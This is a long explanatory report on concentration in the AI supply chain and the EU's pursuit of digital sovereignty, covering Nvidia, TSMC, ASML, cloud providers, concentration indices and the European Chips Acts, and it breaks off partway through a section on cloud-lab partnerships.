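# Concentration in the AI value chain and Europe's pursuit of digital sovereignty

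## The AI value chain, concentration and digital sovereignty

The AI value chain consists of the layers needed to produce an artificial intelligence service, which are specialised chips, cloud computing, data, models and the applications people use. A few firms, most of them American, supply much of what European companies and governments buy in this chain. The European Union (EU) now treats this dependence as an economic and security problem. It pursues digital sovereignty through competition law, rules on public purchasing, public supercomputers, publicly funded models and support for European suppliers. How well these measures can work depends on where in the chain the concentration lies and on what Europe wants from sovereignty, which covers several aims that can conflict.

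### The five layers

The usual division of the AI value chain into layers comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025), by two BIS economists, distinguishes hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. The forces that favour a few suppliers differ between layers, but a small set of terms describes them all. Fixed costs are those a firm pays before it sells anything. Large fixed costs lead to economies of scale, meaning that the cost per unit falls as output grows, so the biggest seller can charge the least. Economies of scope arise when one firm can make two products more cheaply than two separate firms could. A product has a network effect when it gains value as more people use it. Switching costs are the money or effort a customer must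 spend to change supplier, and when they are high enough the customer is locked in.

Hardware mainly means accelerators, chips specialised for AI calculations. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which the Californian company Nvidia first made for video games. Gambacorta and Shreeti put Nvidia's share of the GPU market above 90 per cent. They attribute this to Nvidia's early start and to CUDA, software that programmers use to write code for its chips. CUDA has become the industry standard but works only on Nvidia's GPUs, so customers who switch to AMD or Intel must adapt their code as well as buy new chips. CUDA also becomes more useful as more programmers learn it.

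Cloud companies rent out compute, the computing power that developers need to train and run AI models. The largest, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Data centres have high fixed costs, and customers find it expensive to leave because the companies charge "egress fees" for moving data out and much of the software works only on the seller's platform. The companies' measured market share depends on how the market is defined. Conversable Economist's *The AI Market Ecosystem* (2025), a post on an economics blog, reproduces the BIS economists' figures for 2023 and 2024, in which the three companies held 66 per cent of cloud computing as a whole but nearly 74 per cent of the rental of raw computing infrastructure, which matters most for AI.

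Training data is less concentrated so far. Developers built the early large models mainly on public text, but the supply of unused public text is shrinking. That favours companies with data of their own. Google, Meta and Microsoft can draw on services such as Gmail, Facebook and LinkedIn. A popular service also produces more data, which may improve the model behind it and attract more users. Gambacorta and Shreeti are cautious about this loop, since additional data may add little beyond some point.

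A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The BIS economists counted more than 300 of them from 14 firms. Training one costs a great deal up front, but a developer can spread that cost over many customers and uses, which creates economies of scale and scope. The economists still consider this layer more open to challenge than chips or cloud, partly because the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained a strong model for much less than its American rivals had spent.

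Applications are the easiest layer to enter, because a newcomer can rent someone else's model. Within a narrow market, though, one product may still take nearly the whole market. OpenAI's ChatGPT received 60 per cent of chatbot visits in 2024, despite many similar products.

These shares are now two or three years old. Commenting on them, Conversable Economist said that a firm dominant in early 2025 might lose its position within months, whatever governments did. That argument is somewhat persuasive for models and applications, but less so for cloud, where the same three companies still lead.

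### Rent, vertical integration and foreclosure

Few suppliers are not in themselves a harm. Economists worry about three things that can follow.

Economic rent is income above what a supplier needs to stay in the market, and it lasts only where rivals cannot easily enter. Egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out, are a likely example. According to World Commerce Review's *Big techs' AI empire*, the large cloud companies charge more for this than the transfer costs them, and more than their smaller competitors charge. Nvidia's gross margin of over 70 per cent probably includes rent as well, though that margin also has to cover research costs.

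Vertical integration is one firm's control of several successive layers. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, designs chips for running models, rents out cloud computing and develops the Qwen family of models. *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a BIS study by Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), covers Alibaba as one of its cases and also measures the trend in vertical integration among listed American companies. They used a language model to classify the firms' businesses from their annual filings. In the early 2000s, today's large AI firms each worked in two of the five layers on average, and they now work in three or four.

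Foreclosure means using control over an essential input, or over a route to customers, to shut out rivals in another layer. A cloud company that sells its own model could make a competing developer wait behind other customers for accelerators. Exclusive contracts can also shut out rivals by tying up customers. When Gambacorta and Shreeti wrote in 2025, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI bound OpenAI to Azure, so other cloud companies could not compete for one of the industry's largest customers.

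Frost and colleagues do not treat integration as bad in itself, since it can lower costs and the giants currently compete hard with one another. They worry about what comes later, because innovative industries often go through an early phase of intense competition, after which many firms leave and the survivors control inputs that any newcomer would need.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms in the market. A market with a single firm has an HHI of 100², or 10,000, while one with ten equal firms has an HHI of 1,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms disproportionate weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value.

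In cloud computing, for example, Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, a market research release from February 2026, lists world shares of 28 per cent for Amazon, 21 for Microsoft and 14 for Google. The squares of these shares add up to 1,421. Smaller firms hold the other 37 per cent, and because none has much more than 4 per cent, their squares add about 145 at most. The full Herfindahl-Hirschman index is therefore between 1,421 and about 1,570, the same as in a market of six or seven equal firms. United States authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, a threshold that was 2,500 until 2023.

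The index has since fallen slightly. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy's third-quarter 2026 shares as 26, 19 and 16 per cent, whose squares add up to 1,293. Over the year Amazon lost three points and Google gained three.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the same index to the whole chain, from the models down to the minerals in the chips. The table gives the main results, as of July 2026. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside an accelerator, and advanced packaging joins memory and processor into a working unit. Leading-edge lithography prints the finest circuits, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

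| Layer or step | Largest share | Shares counted by | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one developer) | firm | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms together) | firm | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one of three makers) | firm | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | firm | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | country | 9,804 |
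| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | firm | about 10,000 |

On these figures, concentration is modest near the user and extreme near the raw materials, and Akimitsu complains that regulators look mostly at the markets near the user. The figures understate concentration where a source groups small suppliers together, because Akimitsu leaves out their squared shares. The cloud figure of 1,410, for example, is the sum of the squares of 29, 20 and 13, the three shares in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), with nothing added for other suppliers. For accelerators, Akimitsu reports only that one firm supplies about 86 per cent, but that share alone contributes 7,396 to the index.

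The lowest number in the table is also the least reliable. It is based on traffic through OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many models from one account. The data exclude people who use a chatbot directly, companies that buy from a model developer or through their cloud provider, and anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters users can download) on their own machines. Chinese developers' models received about 66 per cent of the traffic in July 2026, but this probably reflects the choices of software developers who compare models on such a platform more than what banks and ministries pay for. Akimitsu concedes that the data are a snapshot and "not a census".

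The model layer looks much more concentrated when measured by revenue or chatbot visits. According to BIS figures reproduced by Conversable Economist, OpenAI's GPT-4 took 69 per cent of the world's generative AI revenue in 2023, which implies a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 4,761. ChatGPT's 60 per cent share of chatbot visits in 2024 implies at least 3,600. Both figures are old, and the market has certainly become less concentrated since, but the difference between the measures is too large to dismiss. Akimitsu has shown that the model layer is competitive for developers who can switch models freely. Whether it is competitive for everyone else remains an open question.

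Akimitsu then repeats the calculation by country for frontier models, meaning those among the most capable of their time. The index by developer stays near 500 throughout, while the index by developer's nationality rises from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models released up to July, so 2025, the last complete year, is more reliable. That year Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones 68, which gives an index of about 4,040 from those two countries alone. All other countries, including those in Europe, account for the remaining 17 models.

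Cloud computing also looks much more concentrated when shares are counted by country instead of by firm. Haranas lists eight American companies that each have at least 2 per cent of the world market and together have 74 per cent. Squaring that combined share gives 5,476, compared with about 1,410 when firms are counted separately. Neither measure is right for every purpose. Counting by country treats rival companies as one, which makes sense when the concern is an export ban that binds them all, but very little sense when a customer is negotiating price.

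### Price and lost supply

A chokepoint is a layer with so few suppliers that losing one stops everything that depends on it. Akimitsu argues that losing an input from a chokepoint is a greater threat than a monopolist overcharging for it. This argument depends on the input's share of a product's cost.

Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, and suppose each unit needs a quantity x of some input at price p. The input's share of the cost is θ = px/C. A small rise in the price then raises the cost of the product in proportion to that share:

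∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

Akimitsu calls gallium's share of the cost of a chip negligible. If it were a hypothetical thousandth, doubling the price of gallium would raise the chip's cost by 0.1 per cent, too little for anyone to notice. But if the gallium stopped arriving, the factory could not make the chip at any price. China placed gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

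This conclusion is convincing for minerals such as gallium, but less so when Akimitsu extends it to the whole chain. Equipment is the largest part of the full cost of an AI data centre, as Akimitsu acknowledges, so by the same formula customers bear much of any rise in Nvidia's prices. Europe's dependence on accelerators therefore exposes it to high prices as well as to a cut in supply.

### Relationships and profits

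In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, published in November, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) measured concentration by counting business relationships instead of using market shares. They started from 36 model developers and searched Google month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026, for news of deals and partnerships. A language model then extracted who supplied, financed or worked with whom from over 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. A company's "share" is its share of all the relationships, counted once a month.

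The resulting index is very low. For the whole network it is 0.020 out of a maximum of 1, or 200 on the usual scale, on which compute and hardware score 540 and models 360. Relationships are still very unequally distributed, with the best-connected tenth of companies having 80 per cent of them. The index is low because it covers thousands of companies that no competition authority would place in one market.

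A count of this kind also gives a small pilot project the same weight in a given month as a contract worth billions. ASML is missing from the study's rankings of the best-connected companies, although nobody can make an advanced chip without its machines, because a monopolist with a few large customers has few relationships to count. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. They also conclude that concentration is rising, but only two of their three measures support this. The third, the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same index value, has been going up, which means a more even spread. The method is useful for tracing who connects with whom across layers, where Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic appear repeatedly.

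Neither method shows who earns the profit. Revenue shares are based on what customers pay a firm before it pays its own suppliers, so the same money can be counted at several layers. Suppose a company pays €100 for access to a chatbot. The developer might pay €60 of that to a cloud company for compute, and the cloud company might spend €30 on accelerators. Each of the three sellers counts what it receives as revenue, and the developer could have by far the largest share of its market while making little or no profit. Usage shares are an even weaker guide to profit, because the developer of an open-weight model may earn nothing when someone else runs it.

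Growth in market share does not guarantee profit. Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud providers for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many such newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

### Digital sovereignty and its aims

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre defines digital sovereignty as the EU's ability to exercise "strategic independence in the digital domain" while keeping its connections to the rest of the world open. The definition appears in *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a European Parliament briefing on a law that the Commission proposed in June 2026. The Centre divides digital sovereignty into four dimensions: people's rights and skills; competitive and innovative markets; the security of infrastructure, data and software;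 and governance that is legitimate at home and influential abroad.

That is broad enough to justify almost any digital policy. In practice three aims matter most, and politicians often speak as if any measure that serves one serves all three.

More competition means that customers have a real choice of supplier, so that no supplier can collect large rents or shut out rivals. The EU's main instrument for this aim is the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 regulation that lets the Commission designate very large platform companies as "gatekeepers" when businesses depend on their services to reach users. Gatekeepers must obey a fixed list of duties and prohibitions, such as a ban on ranking their own products above those of rivals, or face heavy fines. The HHI by firm is a reasonable first measure of success for this aim, but it does not measure dependence on foreign suppliers, since a market can be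 perfectly competitive even if every supplier is American.

Security of supply means that a service continues even if a foreign government, a company or an accident disrupts it. The relevant index for this is concentration by country, which a second American cloud provider does not lower. A stockpile of spare chips or the ability to move a hospital's records to another provider within days would improve security without adding competitors.

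A home industry means that European firms earn the revenue, employ the engineers and pay the taxes, which concentration indices do not measure. ASML, the only European company among the twenty AI giants that Frost and colleagues list, is a home industry with no competition. A European cloud company that runs on Nvidia's accelerators adds to home industry but does not reduce dependence on Nvidia. If public bodies must buy from that company, competition for their contracts may shrink.

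This aim has the furthest to go of the three. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) identifies 1,246 firms that produce AI across 32 economies and finds the biggest markets in China and the United States. Frost and colleagues warn that a country that builds its own AI capacity gains some resilience but pays again for fixed investments that others have already made, usually with fewer customers to spread them over.

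## Chips: Nvidia, its suppliers and the European Chips Acts

Europe has no large maker of AI accelerators. Its cloud companies, research laboratories and public computing centres buy most of theirs from Nvidia, which designs chips in California and pays other companies, mostly in East Asia, to make them. Further up that supply chain, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The EU is therefore very strong in one step of chipmaking but weak in most others. It adopted the European Chips Act in 2023 to change this, and the Commission proposed a successor in June 2026.

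### What Nvidia earns

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, slightly more than twice the figure a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of producing the goods, was 74.8 per cent.

Research accounts for little of that margin. All operating expenses, including research, came to $9.2 billion of the roughly $87 billion left after production costs. Some of the remaining profit is a return on work that Nvidia funded long before anyone could be sure AI would be profitable. But Nvidia keeps 67 cents of every dollar of revenue as operating profit and could charge much less and stay in business, so much of this income is probably rent. 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on Nvidia's rivals from a Chinese business site, puts the price of a high-end accelerator at about $30,000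 and Nvidia's margin about 20 points above its closest competitor's.

Nvidia's market share depends on what is counted. The same article puts it at about 90 per cent of AI accelerators, close to the 86 per cent that Akimitsu reports. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts Nvidia's share of computing power at somewhat more than 60 per cent. Google and Amazon have most of the rest, in chips they design themselves and use largely in their own data centres. Epoch AI's figure is the better guide to who controls the world's compute because it includes chips that are not sold on the open market, though Epoch AI warns that most companies do not disclose how many chips they ship. The figure near 90 per cent better describes the market for a European buyer who wants to own accelerators.

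secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing, attributes $60.1 billion of data-centre revenue to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Sales to the second group nearly tripled in a year, while the same figures imply that sales to hyperscalers grew by about 70 per cent. Unlike hyperscalers, most customers in the faster-growing group cannot afford to design their own chips, which leaves them with fewer alternatives to Nvidia.

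### The accelerator, CUDA and the network

Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, work that a chip can split into many small calculations and do at the same time. A GPU does thousands of these at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. GPUs are also programmable, so the same chip stays useful when developers change the design of their models. The alternative is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), which is built for one kind of task and can be cheaper to run. However, the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* notes that the high cost of designing ASICs has mostly limited them to the largest technology companies.

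CUDA makes Nvidia's chips hard to replace. Nvidia released it in 2007, when few people used GPUs for anything but graphics. Most AI developers now work in a framework such as PyTorch and do not write CUDA code themselves. The framework passes the heavy calculations to libraries that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for each generation of chip. A rival must supply libraries that are as fast and reliable. The customer's engineers must then rewrite whatever they tuned by hand for Nvidia's hardware and check that the model still gives the same results.

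The cost of moving software off CUDA deters small customers much more than large ones. If the move costs a company F once and each chip it then buys is cheaper by s, switching pays only if the company buys more than F/s chips. With invented figures of €20 million for the move and €5,000 saved per chip, it would need to buy more than 4,000. A laboratory that orders hundreds of thousands would easily recover the €20 million, but a university that wants 200 would save only €1 million. This puts Europe at a disadvantage, because few of its buyers order on the largest scale.

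Networking is the third source of income. Developers train a large model on thousands of accelerators that exchange results constantly, so a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. Nvidia bought the Israeli networking company Mellanox in 2020 and now sells whole racks, such as the Vera Rubin NVL72, in which 72 GPUs work almost as one machine. Networking brought in $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). That was 162 per cent more than a year earlier and about 16 per cent of data-centre revenue.

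Nvidia's lead is less secure in network chips than in accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that in March the American chip designer Broadcom began volume production of a network chip that carries 102.4 terabits a second. Nvidia's competing product was not due in volume until the second half of the year.

### Buying capacity in advance

A rival with a good chip and good software still has to get the chip made, and Nvidia has already reserved much of the capacity for that. Its commitments to future purchases from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. The $390 billion is about 13 times what Nvidia spent on producing its goods in the quarter to October. In August, *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026), a report by the South Korean news agency Yonhap, attributed the $279 billion mainly to long-term memory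 contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

The contracts also cover advanced packaging and substrates, the small boards that connect chips to the rest of the machine. The Taiwanese company Kinsus will expand its production of advanced substrates for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the present level, with the extra capacity due in the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia has agreed to nearly $3 billion of support, some of it paid in advance, for new packaging plants that the American company Amkor is building in Arizona and South Korea. It is also putting several billion dollars into the Taiwanese packager SPIL, whose capacity dedicated to Nvidia will grow by mid-2029. Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026) reprints the announcement of these commitments.

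Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, describes similar deals with six suppliers in October and concludes that Nvidia now reserves capacity at nearly every stage of the supply chain. Nvidia's money may increase total supply, because suppliers would hesitate to build expensive factories without a guaranteed buyer. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that the same purchases deny rivals enough capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers. If so, the purchases would have the effect of foreclosure, whatever Nvidia's motive. The effect on rivals depends largely on whether suppliers also build capacity that Nvidia has not reserved, but the announcements cover only Nvidia's share.

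The strategy is also risky, because if demand for AI falls, Nvidia will owe hundreds of billions of dollars for parts it cannot use. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and its chief executive until November 2026, had apparently begun to doubt that the strategy was sustainable.

### TSMC and the memory makers

Nvidia owns no chip factories. The OECD calls such a company "fabless" and divides the production of a chip into design, fabrication, and assembly, testing and packaging. Design depends on specialised software, and the OECD finds that a handful of firms dominate the supply of it.

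Fabrication means printing circuits on silicon discs, called wafers, in plants that cost many billions of dollars. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had over 60 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking in 2024, and 90 per cent for the most advanced chips. Its management said that year that 99 per cent of AI accelerators used TSMC technology. Samsung is the second-largest contract chipmaker. Intel has struggled to keep pace, though it has begun large-scale production of advanced chips in the United States. For its Vera Rubin products, Nvidia relies on TSMC's factories and on CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method, which places the processor and its memory side by side on a shared base.

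Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, which only South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make in quantity. Ordinary memory has long been close to a commodity, with standard designs and prices that rise and fall in cycles. The OECD finds that high-bandwidth memory is different because the technology changes too fast for common standards and customers such as Nvidia order their own versions. That makes it harder to replace one supplier with another.

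The memory makers may now be taking some of Nvidia's rent. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall by about three points, to 71–72 per cent, in the quarter to January 2027, which is worth some $4 billion on its forecast revenue of $130 billion. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next financial year. Customers, including European ones, may therefore pay for the scarcity of memory as well as for the accelerator.

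### ASML and the limits of Europe's leverage

ASML's machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength lets them draw much finer lines than older machines can. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all need them for their most advanced chips. The OECD confirms that Nikon and Canon, the two other large makers of lithography machines, have no working EUV technology. ASML holds 24.9 per cent of a Zeiss subsidiary that supplies its optics.

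In principle this gives Europe leverage, since the Dutch government decides which of ASML's exports need a licence. If a foreign government or company stopped supplying accelerators to Europe, the Netherlands could refuse to license new machines or stop ASML's engineers from servicing installed ones. Refusing new machines would slow the building of factories over several years but leave existing factories running, while stopping service would do harm sooner. Either measure would reduce the world's supply of advanced chips, including the accelerators Europe wanted, and ASML would lose its main customers. The threat is most useful as a deterrent, and only if the other side believes that Europe would accept the damage to itself.

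Having ASML does not give Europe accelerators of its own. ASML sells machines to TSMC, which decides whose chips to print with them. To make accelerators, Europe would also need a competitive chip design, software that developers want to use, an advanced factory, high-bandwidth memory and a packaging plant. The EU has one factory that uses EUV machines, at Leixlip in Ireland, but it belongs to Intel.

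American export rules further weaken the leverage Europe gets from ASML. The United States claims authority over some foreign-made goods that contain American parts or rely on American technology, and ASML's EUV light source comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. The Dutch government has allowed no EUV exports to China since 2019, after pressure from Washington. In October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to some older ASML machines that Dutch rules still let through, and the Netherlands took over the licensing of those machines a year later. Europe would therefore find it hardest to use ASML against the United States, whose companies design nearly all of Europe's accelerators, because the American government can stop ASML's production.

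ASML gives the EU little protection from American export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its "AI diffusion" rule, which would have limited the number of advanced accelerators that companies could ship to most countries, including 17 of the 27 EU member states. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. It did so more because of American objections, including Nvidia's, than because of anything the EU threatened.

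### How durable is Nvidia's position?

Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the most serious challenge to Nvidia. Google has used them in its own data centres since 2015, and Tom's Hardware calls them the most mature of the hyperscalers' chip programmes. According to Epoch AI, they are the reason Google held more AI compute than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025. The OECD wrote earlier that such chips were typically available only through their maker's own cloud, but 虎嗅网 reports that Google and Amazon, whose accelerator is called Trainium, now sell chips to outside customers.

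Shilov (2026) reports one analyst's forecast that Google could build more AI accelerators in 2028 than Nvidia sells. A single forecast two years ahead is weak evidence. Shilov also reports that Google might have to use Intel's factories to reach that number, so the shortage of manufacturing capacity would affect Google too.

The AI laboratories also want alternatives to Nvidia. OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom, and Anthropic has signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for chips from other makers. Yet 虎嗅网 finds that Google and Amazon still spend most of their chip budgets on Nvidia's products. Hyperscalers are building data centres faster than anyone can supply chips, so their own designs have so far mostly supplemented their orders from Nvidia rather than replaced them. Whether the alternatives can displace Nvidia's chips will become clearer when supply catches up with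 demand.

AMD, the second-largest maker of GPUs, more than doubled its quarterly data-centre revenue in a year, to $6.7 billion, including sales of ordinary server processors. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is about 16 times as large. About 150 start-ups are developing more than 200 other AI chip designs, many for inference, the work of running a finished model. Nvidia's dominance was spreading to inference by June 2026, according to *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026), although inference had looked easier for newcomers to enter because it is simpler than training and more sensitive to cost.

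China is the one large market where Nvidia has clearly lost its lead to domestic chipmakers collectively. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, found that Chinese chips had passed half of the market. *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), the investment firm AdValorem's summary of figures from the market researcher IDC, puts Nvidia at 34 per cent of accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026 and Huawei at 28 per cent. An estimate for 2025 put Nvidia at 54 per cent. These shares are based on the number of chips, so they overstate the position of companies that make less powerful ones, and Chinese developers of the most capable models still prefer Nvidia for training.

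American export controls did much to create demand for Chinese chips. They kept Nvidia's best products out of China, so Chinese cloud companies had to buy local chips that they might otherwise have rejected. Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre accelerators in China in its forecast for the quarter to January 2027. Europe could create the same demand only by shutting Nvidia out of its own market, and it has no company like Huawei ready to fill the gap. The controls have also hurt China, whose companies owned only just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

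Nvidia also lost its founder in November 2026, when Huang resigned after the disclosure of personal conduct that the board said broke company rules. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) argues that the company's strength always came from the systems, software and supply chain around the chip as well as the chip itself, and that this view has held up so far. The reported quarter closed before Huang left, so its results prove little, though the raised forecast is slightly better evidence. Nvidia has planned its products up to 2028, and its supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

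Nvidia will probably keep its lead in chips for sale until at least 2028, while its share of the world's compute declines as Google and Amazon build more of their own chips. This shift has limited importance for Europe, because a buyer who moves from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs still has an American supplier that depends on TSMC.

### The first Chips Act

The European Chips Act came into force in September 2023, after a shortage of ordinary chips had stopped car factories across Europe. It pays for research and pilot production lines, lets governments subsidise kinds of factory that are new to Europe, and gives the Commission powers to intervene in a supply crisis. Its headline target, taken from the EU's Digital Decade programme, is for Europe to produce 20 per cent of the world's chips by value in 2030.

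The EU will almost certainly miss its target of a 20 per cent share of the global microchip market by 2030. The European Court of Auditors, in *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), cites a July 2024 Commission forecast that the EU's share will rise from 9.8 per cent in 2022 to 11.7 per cent in 2030.

Much of the difficulty comes from growth in world production. If world production doubles by 2030, as the Commission assumed when it proposed the Act, Europe must double its own output just to keep its share, and roughly quadruple it to go from 9.8 to 20 per cent. On the same assumption, even the forecast share of 11.7 per cent, a gain of less than two percentage points, would require European production to grow to about 2.4 times its 2022 level.

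The most obvious reason for the shortfall is a lack of money. The auditors estimate that funding under the Act will total €86 billion up to 2030, of which the Commission controls about 5 per cent, or €4.5 billion. National governments and companies must provide the rest, and the Commission has no authority to coordinate what governments spend. By comparison, the world's leading chipmakers budgeted €405 billion for investment between 2020 and 2023. The auditors also cite high energy costs, imported raw materials, a shortage of skilled workers and export controls.

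The plan also relied on a few very large projects, so one cancellation could undo much of it. Intel had promised to spend about €30 billion on two advanced factories in Magdeburg, with nearly €10 billion in German subsidies. It postponed them in September 2024 and cancelled them in July 2025. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP has gone ahead, but it will make older types of chip, mainly for cars and industrial machinery.

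The Dresden plant illustrates a flaw in the first Act's main target, a 20 per cent share of world production by value, which does not distinguish chips for car brakes from chips for AI data centres. Europe could reach the target with chips for cars and still import every accelerator it uses. Car chips do matter for security of supply, as the shortage showed, and Europe's chipmakers are good at making them, but AI policy needs a measure that separates the types of chip.

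### Chips Act 2.0

The Commission proposed a second regulation, Chips Act 2.0, on 3 June 2026. It includes joint purchasing and emergency powers over chipmakers' contracts, both of which have precedents in the first Act. Once the Council, which represents the member states, declares a crisis, the first Act lets the Commission buy chips for governments that ask. The Commission can then also order certain chipmakers, chiefly those that have accepted public support, to serve critical sectors such as health or energy before their other customers.

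These powers were slow to activate. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European car makers began to run short of parts that cost a few cents each. The EU never declared a crisis under the Chips Act. A faster procedure would help in a case like this, where the damage mounts within weeks.

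Chipmakers have objected to the Commission having powers over their contracts since it first suggested the idea in 2022. A chip takes months to make, and a factory cannot easily switch from one customer's design to another's. Moving a hospital supplier to the front of the queue delays other customers, whose products may be just as important. Companies fear that foreign customers will avoid European factories if the Commission can delay their orders, and that investors will build elsewhere.

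The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because the United States can give similar orders under its Defense Production Act and still attracts more investment in chip factories than Europe does. But American subsidies and demand may outweigh the risk, and Europe has less of both. Limiting the power to companies that accept public money, as the first Act largely does, seems a reasonable compromise, since those companies know the condition before they build.

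Emergency powers would achieve little for accelerators because they apply only to factories in the EU, and TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and, increasingly, Arizona. The Commission cannot change which orders those factories fill first.

Joint purchasing could do more, since a single European buyer might obtain earlier delivery and better terms than many small ones. But hyperscalers paid Nvidia $60.1 billion in a single quarter, so even a European fund of $10 billion would equal only about two weeks of their spending. Such a fund might get Europe its chips sooner, but it would hardly lower the price. It would also send public money to Nvidia, which would improve security of supply but do nothing for a European chip industry.

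Chips Act 2.0 cannot become law until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text. The first Act took about 19 months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the second would take effect in early 2028, and factories it supported would need several more years to start selling chips.

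## Cloud companies and AI laboratories: who keeps the revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent developers of frontier models, rent most of the accelerators they use, mainly from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These three companies also own shares in the two developers, resell their models and develop competing ones. A European company that pays for OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude therefore sends money to several American firms. How much each firm keeps depends partly on the contracts between them, which have changed substantially since 2023.

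### The partnerships in January 2025

In January 2024 the United States Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered five companies to hand over information about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

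The investors received equity (shares or rights to shares) and certain rights to part of the laboratories' revenue. A revenue share is more secure than equity because the laboratory owes it on every sale, even when operating at a loss. Press reports have put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20 per cent.

The laboratories also had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud, an arrangement that the FTC's staff call circular spending. For example, a cloud company might invest $1 billion in a laboratory that agrees to buy $800 million of compute, which costs $500 million to provide. The investor would then have spent a net $700 million on shares worth $1 billion, and would also report $800 million of new sales. Circular spending can therefore reduce what a cloud company stands to lose and make demand for cloud services look stronger than it is.

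Some contracts gave the laboratories compute at a discount in exchange for making the investor their exclusive or preferred host. The cloud companies could see a laboratory's finances, the performance of its models and its future need for compute. In some cases the partners could place engineers in each other's companies. They also planned chips together, so that the cloud companies' own accelerators would suit the laboratories' models.

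The FTC's staff thought these terms could make it harder for a laboratory to change supplier, both because of the contract and because of the cost of moving its software to other chips. They warned that a cloud company might give its partner's rivals less compute, or use what it learned to improve its own models. The staff described these as risks and did not find that anyone had broken the law. They anonymised or combined much of the information, so readers often cannot tell which contract contained which term.

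### From exclusive hosting to minimum payments

Exclusive hosting has since become much less important. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft took a stake of about 27 per cent and gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. OpenAI in turn committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services.

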